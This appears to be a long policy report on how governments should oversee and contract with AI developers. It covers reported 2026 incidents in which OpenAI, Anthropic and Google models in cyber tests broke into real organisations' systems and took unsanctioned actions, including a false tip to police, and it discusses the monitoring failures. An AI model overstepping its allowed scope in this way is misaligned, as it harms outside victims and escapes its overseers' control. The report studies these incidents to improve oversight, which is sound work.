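Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. Three days later the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found and realised they were probably investigating the same event. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion itself, it would have learned of the attack about a week after the attack began.

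A developer should not make decisions like those of 27 June and 7 July on its own. The leaders responsible for the July response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Stopping the tests in June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later used a different weakness. But an outside investigator who asked for all earlier signs of trouble might have connected them. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

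OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively dismiss a serious alert about it within 30 minutes. It also plans to specify who can stop a model, notify victims or approve a restart. Under the plan, OpenAI's own staff would make these decisions, with oversight from a board committee and no stated role for government. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. An outside investigator could check this calculation by replaying the records.

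The companies did most of the investigating. Hugging Face published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help its lawyers and check the main findings. METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour.

When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on proprietary AI models blocked its requests for help. It used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its cyber models through a programme for trusted defenders. A government could arrange this kind of access for hospitals and utilities before they need it.

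Experts also differed about the cause. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that describing an AI agent as acting on its own takes some of the blame off the company, even though people chose to switch off the agent's safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, emphasised how little human direction the models had needed. The two points are compatible but lead to different remedies, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to write the official account.

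The public record contains little about what the government did. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Standard that the company had communicated and been transparent with law enforcement and other authorities, none of which the article names. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). These accounts don't show whether any agency examined the logs, asked OpenAI to stop a model or reviewed its decision to restart.

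### Anthropic and the outside evaluator

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic stopped all such tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that all three happened in exercises run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The test machines had internet access by mistake, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

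Anthropic notified Irregular and affected organisations on 27 July and published the cases three days later. It had not yet contacted one of the three organisations, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. CyberScoop reported that two of them had not detected the intrusions before hearing from Anthropic. Unlike in the attack on Hugging Face, the victims depended on the developer even to learn of the intrusions.

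Anthropic's first search also missed a case. In August, before METR had reviewed anything, Anthropic was gathering records to share with it and found a set of runs that the search had left out, including a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that by September the company had notified everyone affected and signed an agreement for an outside review.

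The role of public bodies in these cases is unclear. Help Net Security's detailed account mentions none, though Anthropic may have told some. A reader therefore cannot tell whether any official checked the list of victims.

### When a government runs the test

On 28 July UK AISI had an incident of its own. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and found that agents had targeted real people and organisations. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

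UK AISI could act quickly because it controlled the machines and held the logs. It also notified GitHub, where the agents had been active, and worked with it to remove what they had left behind. It planned an independent review by METR, which a public body investigating itself needs as much as a company does.

Public control did not prevent the incident, however. The agents' actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its tests. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider a risk that had seemed acceptable with weaker models. If governments and developers had an agreed way to warn each other, one organisation's incident could lead the others to pause similar tests the same day.

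### Governments as victims

Some of the organisations affected in 2026 were public bodies. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists an Australian government Medicare portal and US State Department forms. It counts roughly 30 cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

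OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so an agency notified after 84 days would have six days to save its own evidence.

The article mainly criticises the October practices for addressing the organisations that run the agents and giving little help to those the agents attack. Its author works for a company that could sell such help, but the point is sound. A ministry should keep its logs for at least a year and publish a contact address that developers can use at any hour. It should treat a developer's account of what its agent tried to do as one piece of evidence, and use its own logs to establish what changed.

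### Deepwater Horizon

The US government depended on BP in a similar way in 2010. On 20 April a blowout at the company's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil began to escape about 1,500 metres below the surface. President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. Two of its staff papers, *Stopping the Spill* and *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, describe how officials dealt with BP, which was both responsible for the disaster and best equipped to stop the leak.

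Under US law, the company responsible for an oil spill must pay for the response. It normally also does much of the work, under federal direction. BP and its contractors had the ships, underwater robots and engineers needed to close a deep-water well, while the government had little of this equipment or expertise. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had only a few people at BP's command centre in Houston. They checked whether BP's plans were safe, but did not try to judge whether the plans would work or to suggest alternatives. One of the agency's employees told the commission that the industry had ten times as much expertise as the agency. Another pointed out that the industry drew the best people by paying higher salaries.

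In early May BP lowered a large steel dome over the main leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. Obama then sent Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to Houston with a team of scientists. Experts from the national laboratories and the US Geological Survey joined them. At first they mainly advised BP. Most had little experience of oil wells, but they brought useful skills, such as using gamma rays to see the position of the valves inside the failed safety device on top of the well.

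Nobody knew how much oil was escaping, and the estimates varied enormously.

| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | BP and the Coast Guard | 1,000 |
| 28 April | A scientist at NOAA, the federal ocean agency | 5,000 |
| 13 May | Independent scientists, using video | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| 27 May | A government technical group | 12,000 to 19,000 |
| 15 June | Government scientists | 35,000 to 60,000 |
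| 2 August | Government scientists | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

The figure of 5,000 came from one scientist's rough calculation, but it remained the official estimate for four weeks. BP's underwater robots were filming the leak, but the public did not see the first short video until 12 May. Within a day, independent scientists had used it to produce much higher estimates.

The low estimate may have harmed the response. On 26 May, when the official estimate was still 5,000 barrels a day, BP began the "top kill", an attempt to stop the oil by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well. According to BP's vice president of engineering, this was unlikely to work against a flow of more than 15,000 barrels a day. After three attempts failed, BP suggested that the mud had escaped through damage deep in the well. The flow may instead have been too strong, but BP's explanation made everyone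 involved more cautious about sealing the well from the top, because oil could then escape through the damage and burst through the seabed.

After this failure, the government's scientists took a much larger role. They questioned BP's assumptions, made it plan for worse outcomes and consulted engineers from other oil companies. BP now needed the government's agreement for major steps. Some BP staff thought the extra questions slowed the work, and in July officials delayed the closure of a new cap by a day to review the risks.

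Before closing the cap, the two sides agreed on how to interpret the pressure inside it. A reading below 6,000 pounds per square inch would suggest a serious leak, and BP would have to reopen the well within six hours. A reading above 7,500 would suggest that the well was sound. On 15 July BP closed the last valve and stopped the flow after 87 days. The pressure settled at about 6,600, in the uncertain range.

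BP wanted to keep the well closed, while several government scientists feared a leak and were inclined to reopen it. Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey modeled the oil reservoir overnight and found that an intact well could produce this pressure if the reservoir had lost more oil than the scientists had assumed. Officials kept the cap closed, extending the test a day at a time while they watched for leaks. BP sealed the well with cement in August, and a relief well confirmed in September that it was dead.

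BP's engineers were right about the cap, although BP had a strong interest in that answer. Hsieh's work let officials agree for reasons they could check. Without it, they would have had to choose between trusting BP and letting more oil into the sea.

The amount of oil also determined BP's legal penalty. The government argued that 4.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf, after subtracting what BP collected, while BP argued for 2.45 million. At the maximum penalty of $4,300 a barrel, the difference came to about $7.5 billion. In 2015 the judge put the figure at 3.19 million. BP had already pleaded guilty in January 2013 to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow. A developer has a similar interest in how many systems its agent entered, so someone else should count them.

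Industry built most of the new equipment. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a company that keeps caps and other containment equipment ready, and a second group offered a rival system. The government began requiring companies to show, before drilling in deep water, that they could obtain such equipment. It also replaced the Minerals Management Service, separating safety enforcement from leasing and revenue collection. The commission wanted the government to keep its own experts in stopping a blowout and measuring the flow, so it would not have to gather them during the next disaster.

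An AI incident may leave no time to assemble a team of experts. Chu's team reached Houston about three weeks after the blowout, whereas OpenAI's models did most of their damage at Hugging Face in about two days. A government needs a few people who already know each developer's systems, have clearance to read its logs and can reach its engineers at night. It could also ask another developer for help, as officials asked BP's competitors, provided that it protects the affected developer's secrets and treats the rival's advice as carefully as the affected developer's.

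### Gold Eagle and the order of repairs

An agent that breaks into a system may reveal a flaw in software that thousands of other organisations use. After OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in JFrog's software, OpenAI reported those flaws directly to JFrog. Developers' models can also find many flaws when they search for them deliberately. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, and its usefulness depends heavily on who decides which repairs come first.

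A developer can give a clearinghouse a description of each flaw, evidence that it is real and a suggested repair. It can also estimate how easily an attacker with a similar model would find the same flaw, which few others could judge. But software makers and the volunteers who maintain free software can repair only a limited number of flaws at once. If a developer reports 1,000 flaws and engineers can fix 50 a week, a flaw in hospital equipment that is 900th in the queue would wait about 18 weeks.

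If the developer helps to set the order in which flaws are repaired, all three kinds of conflict of interest can arise. Its objectivity is impaired if the list includes flaws in its own products, a competitor's products or software that its largest customers use. It could bias the ground rules towards the types of flaw that its own repair tools handle best, which would help it sell those tools. If it sees other developers' reports before the repairs are ready, it can protect its own customers first and learn what rival models can do.

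A clearinghouse should therefore let developers supply evidence but have public officials set the order under published criteria. CISA already does something similar when it catalogues flaws that attackers are known to be using and sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to repair them. For flaws that nobody has yet exploited, officials could consider how many essential services use the software, how much harm an attack would do and how soon other models are likely to find the flaw. They should record any developer's request to move a flaw up or down the list, and publish those requests once the repairs are complete.

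Government can also have a conflict of interest, because intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret to use against foreign targets. The United States has a formal process for deciding when to do this. If a clearinghouse sends its reports to those agencies before it tells the software's maker, developers and researchers may stop contributing. The officials who rank the repairs should work for an agency whose main job is cyber defence, and a flaw should go to the people who can fix it as soon as it is confirmed.

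## Writing the agreement and planning the exit

A public body that accepts a developer's help should settle in writing who keeps the evidence, who may publish it and what happens when the help ends. How much of this it can enforce depends on the agreement's legal form.

### The forms open to a US agency

| Form | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Buying a service for the agency's own use | The agency normally has to hold a competition, which takes time |
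| Cooperative research agreement | Joint research in which a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and data | The company can pay the laboratory, but the laboratory can't pay the company |
| Other-transaction agreement | Research or prototypes on terms that the two sides negotiate from scratch | Only some agencies have this power, and few protections apply automatically |
| Gift | Accepting something without paying for it | The agency needs a law that lets it accept gifts of that kind |

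A procurement contract gives the agency the strongest starting position. The government can end it for its own convenience. A contractor that disputes an instruction usually has to keep working and seek money later (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). This matters most during an incident, when the agency has no time to bargain.

Under an other-transaction agreement, the agency has these rights only if it negotiated them. An office can use this freedom to write terms on model access that no standard clause covers, but if it forgets to ask for notice before withdrawal, it will have no right to any. Tillipman adds that a developer's model may reach the government inside another company's product. Some important terms may then be in a commercial agreement between the two companies, which the agency did not sign.

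A cooperative research agreement suits work that both sides want to learn from, such as the chemistry benchmark Scale AI developed with CAISSI. It suits routine testing less well, because the laboratory cannot pay for extra work. US law also lets the laboratory keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, so an office that intends to publish should say so in the agreement.

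A law lets the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, accept gifts of property. A donated server is clearly property, but the department's lawyers would have to decide whether computing credits are. A donor also has little to lose by stopping. Gifts are therefore better for equipment the agency will keep than for a service it will come to rely on.

### The ban on voluntary services

Section 1342 of title 31 of the US Code bars federal officials from accepting voluntary services except in "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". The ban stops agencies from getting around the budget that Congress sets, and protects them from being billed later by someone who worked without a contract.

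An agency can still accept free ("gratuitous") services if both sides have agreed in writing that the supplier will receive no payment, according to a 2024 ProPublica investigation. They should sign the agreement before the work starts.

The emergency exception is narrow. It excludes ongoing, regular functions of government unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property, according to an amendment quoted in a Justice Department opinion published by OPM, the federal personnel office. If an AI agent is shutting down equipment in a federal hospital, the hospital can probably accept unpaid help from the developer's engineers at once. If they offer to stay for a month and test the hospital's other systems, the emergency is over, and the hospital needs a written agreement.

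### Free offers in Britain and the EU

British departments often use memoranda of understanding, such as those the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These set out shared aims but are not legally binding, so a department that needs guaranteed notice or access should put those terms in a contract.

The EU Financial Regulation sets a stricter rule for the EU's own institutions. If a donation is worth €50,000 or more and would bring costs above 10% of its value, the European Parliament and the Council must authorise it. For example, if a developer offered an EU agency €1 million of credits, and the agency would have to spend €150,000 on staff and security to use them, it would need that authorisation. A national ministry could adopt the same test so that officials have to estimate the cost of a free offer before they accept it.

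### Seven clauses

| Clause | What to write | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of evidence and findings | The public body owns the test designs, logs, scores and conclusions, and receives copies every week | The supplier leaves, or faces a lawsuit, and the record goes with it |
| Freedom to publish | The supplier has ten working days to identify trade secrets, and officials decide what to remove | An unwelcome result stays secret |
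| Separate staff | The supplier's lobbyists and sales staff stay out of the work, and officials who regulate the supplier do not manage it | Free help becomes a way to influence regulation |
| Portable tools and data | Tests run on at least two developers' models, and data is in open formats | Changing supplier means starting again |
| Training of public staff | Named employees learn to do the work and then repeat it alone | Staff can operate the supplier's product but cannot do the job without it |
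| Notice before withdrawal | Either side gives at least six months' notice, and the service continues unchanged until then | The supplier withdraws after a bad result, or officials cut off a service that others still need |
| End date tied to a capacity target | The agreement ends on a fixed date, by which the public body must be able to do specified work itself | Temporary help becomes permanent because nobody decided to end it |

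The best clauses don't need a court to enforce them. A right to receive all the logs when the agreement ends is only useful if the supplier cooperates then, when relations may be at their worst. If the supplier had to send copies every week, the public body would lose at most a week of evidence. Such clauses matter most for free services, because the public body has no payment to withhold if the supplier breaks its promises.

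The notice clause needs a safety exception. A developer that discovers its model is attacking other networks should be able to stop the model immediately. The developer should then explain the decision in writing and offer a substitute, so that it cannot use a vague safety concern to end an awkward test.

US agencies have some official support for seeking portability. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 tells them to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor, and GSA, the federal purchasing agency, cites the memorandum in announcing its latest agreement with OpenAI.

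The end date is the hardest clause to write. If the agreement ends only when the public body reaches its target, it could continue indefinitely because the body never hires the staff it needs. With a fixed end date, hospitals may lose a service that nobody is ready to replace. A ministry could combine the two by setting an 18-month deadline for four of its employees to be able to run eight standard tests without the supplier. If they miss it, the minister could extend the agreement once, for six months, after publishing the reason and a plan to fix it. The yearly tests that reveal displacement can also measure progress towards the target.

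### OpenAI's programme for oversight bodies

In August 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to public bodies that oversee the use of AI in national security. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), the company will also help them try out tools for examining AI-assisted government decisions. A reviewer could use such a tool to see an official's prompts, the model's responses and any other software the model used.

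The programme does best on ownership. OpenAI promises that the institutions, "and not OpenAI", will keep control of the evidence, outputs and findings. This is a strong commitment, but OpenAI made it in an announcement rather than a contract, so each institution should turn it into binding terms. Those terms should also cover any copies on OpenAI's servers and records of what reviewers searched for.

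It is less clear whether the institution can publish its findings. The same sentence adds that they will remain available only to authorised government officials. This is sensible for classified evidence, but a legislative committee may want to publish an unclassified report. If the institution controls its findings, it should decide who reads them, and the agreement should state this.

OpenAI commits to training, but not to how many people it will train or what they should be able to do afterwards. It promises tools that work with other companies' models or systems "where feasible", which leaves the company to judge what is feasible. The announcement does not mention separate staff or notice before withdrawal. OpenAI plans the work for the next year and will judge it partly by whether reviewers are better able to do their jobs. That is a good aim, but the company sets no target that would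 show when an institution no longer needs help.

Staff separation is the most serious omission, because the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models on classified networks. An inspector might use OpenAI's tool to examine a decision that OpenAI's model helped to make. The institution could check for bias by planting 40 errors in old records, 20 from OpenAI's model and 20 from a competitor's. If the tool finds 18 of the competitor's errors but only 9 of OpenAI's, reviewers should stop using it for cases that involve OpenAI.

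The programme is also small. If 20 institutions shared the $5 million equally, each would receive $250,000, which is less than the Institute for Progress estimates one technical employee costs per year. The programme could help existing reviewers work faster, but an institution with no technical staff would still need to hire some.

### The cost of leaving a discount agreement

An agency can work out the cost of leaving before it signs. Under its latest agreement with the US government, described in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI waives its licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. Both discounts run from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 and are also available to state, local and tribal governments.

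For an agency with 10,000 users, the waiver is worth:

10,000 × $15 × 27 months = $4.05 million

Suppose the agency's usage would cost $1 million a year at list price. The table shows what it would pay each year.

| Yearly cost | During the agreement | If list prices returned |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $0 | $1.8 million |
| Usage | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | $0.5 million | $2.8 million |

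The cost would rise by $2.3 million a year, to 5.6 times its earlier level. This assumes that the agency keeps all 10,000 users, their usage stays the same, all of it qualifies for the discount and OpenAI does not change its list prices. The agency could reduce the bill by dropping people who rarely use the service. With 3,000 licences and the same usage, it would pay $1.54 million. It might also negotiate another discount. But if usage doubled, the bill at list prices would be $3.8 million.

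The example's licence fee of $180 a year is realistic. Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reported that an earlier federal contract had a close price, $191 per user.

The terms have already changed once, when OpenAI's earlier $1 offer expired on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk. GSA described those early deals as a way for agencies to try the technology before a long purchasing process, with payment for usage as the next step. Agencies therefore had fair warning that the price would rise.

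An agency should plan for the end of the discount well before December 2028, because agencies normally prepare their budget requests for federal financial year 2029 in 2027, when they will still be paying the lower price. That financial year starts on 1 October 2028, so it would include three months at the lower price and nine at list prices. In the example, the service would cost about $2.2 million that year.

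The agreement has no minimum order, so an agency can legally stop at any time. The practical difficulty is the cost of switching. Let R be a rival's yearly price, S the one-off cost of moving to it and n the number of years over which the agency compares the two. Staying is cheaper as long as the current supplier charges less than:

R + S/n

If the rival charges $1.8 million a year, moving costs $3 million and the agency looks three years ahead, OpenAI can charge up to $2.8 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving. OpenAI could therefore return to list prices, $1 million a year above the rival's, and the agency would still save nothing by moving. If portable tools cut the cost of moving to $600,000, the limit would fall to $2 million a year. The agency would then have a good reason to leave, and a much better chance of negotiating a lower price.

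### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Microsoft used a free offer in this way after the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies. In summer 2021 President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services, gave agencies its most advanced security tools free for up to a year, and sent consultants to install them.

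The tools were part of a licence called G5, which retailed for nearly 60% more than the G3 licence many federal employees had. Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that all the Defense Department customers that took the offer paid for G5 when their agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did too.

The salespeople said they had expected this, because few customers would undo months of installation and training. They also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products that G5 made redundant. Following this advice made it harder for an agency to leave G5, because it no longer had an alternative running.

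Microsoft replied that it had acted on an urgent request from the administration and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, said the department chose the tools because it knew they worked. Both points have some merit, since the agencies needed better protection quickly and some might have chosen G5 in an open competition. But agencies that had installed G5 and removed its rivals could no longer compare the products on equal terms.

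The legal forms made little difference. Microsoft supplied the consultants under gratuitous services agreements and treated the software as a 100% discount on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the free software might break the rule against accepting gratuities from companies seeking government business, though he knew of no earlier case that applied the rule this way.

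Better clauses might have helped more than a different legal form. The agreements could have capped the price after the free year, or required each agency to hold a competition before that year ended. Agencies could also have kept a rival product running in a few offices, paying for both for a while to learn whether G5 was worth the extra money. The case also shows why a training clause should specify skills rather than products, since Microsoft's consultants trained federal employees to use Microsoft's tools.

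### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Microsoft customers stayed because leaving was expensive. The Pentagon decided to leave Anthropic anyway, and needed more than seven months to do it.

Anthropic was one of the four developers with 2025 Pentagon agreements. Its Claude models were the first from an advanced AI company to run on the military's classified networks. They also ran inside Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting.

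In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon wanted another supplier, according to the mostly undisputed account of the talks in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

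| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out; OpenAI announces a deal for classified systems hours later |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo orders commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 10 September | The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says about 90% of the move is complete |
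| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's ban |
| 5 October | The Pentagon announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic promised to keep its models available for as long as the military needed them during a handover. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk but still needed its models. It told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other defence contractors to use it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

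Replacing Claude was slow. A contractor quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) said that approving replacements for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Maven contained many instructions and workflows written with Anthropic's coding tool. The 6 March memo allowed exemptions only for critical work with no workable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

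The contractor's estimate proved too pessimistic, but the Pentagon still missed its own deadline by more than a month. Accounts of the last stage conflict. Michael said all the Maven work had moved months before September, while people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before the October announcement (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline).

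Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that some Maven users preferred the newer models. A second approved supplier would have helped the Pentagon whichever side was right about the restrictions.

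The two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. The California court considered a law on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" and found that the law did not apply to Anthropic. The court also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. It stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Washington court considered a broader law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks met this definition, whatever Anthropic's motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced lawful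 restrictions it disliked.

For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude, and the California ruling against the wider restrictions stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request.

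National Law Review points out that, under the appeals court's reasoning, ordinary features such as a supplier's ability to send updates or cut off a customer that doesn't pay might count as supply chain risks. An agreement should therefore list every way the supplier can change, restrict or stop the service, and state when it may do so. If either side wants different terms, the existing terms should continue through the notice period. With that clause in place, a three-day deadline would have started a planned handover.

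A public body should also keep its testing agreement separate from its purchases, because a government that stops buying a developer's products still needs to know what the developer's models can do. CAISI's agreement to test Anthropic's models was still in place in May, more than two months after Trump's order.

### Setting the notice period

A public body can work out how much notice it needs from a supplier by listing the steps of replacing that supplier in order and adding up the time they take. A testing office might need two months to choose a new supplier, six to get security approval, three to move its tests and one to run both systems side by side, for a total of 12 months. If it already has a second supplier with security approval, it can skip the first two steps and needs only four months. Six months' notice would then leave two months to spare for mistakes, whereas an office with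 no second supplier would be without a service for six months.

The office should check these estimates by working without its main supplier for one week a year. Staff should run a standard test and an incident drill using only their own copies of the data, their own tools and the second supplier's model. They will probably find small problems that no contract would reveal, such as a password that only the supplier's engineer knows or a scoring script that works with only one company's model. Fixing these problems will make the real exit shorter and cheaper.
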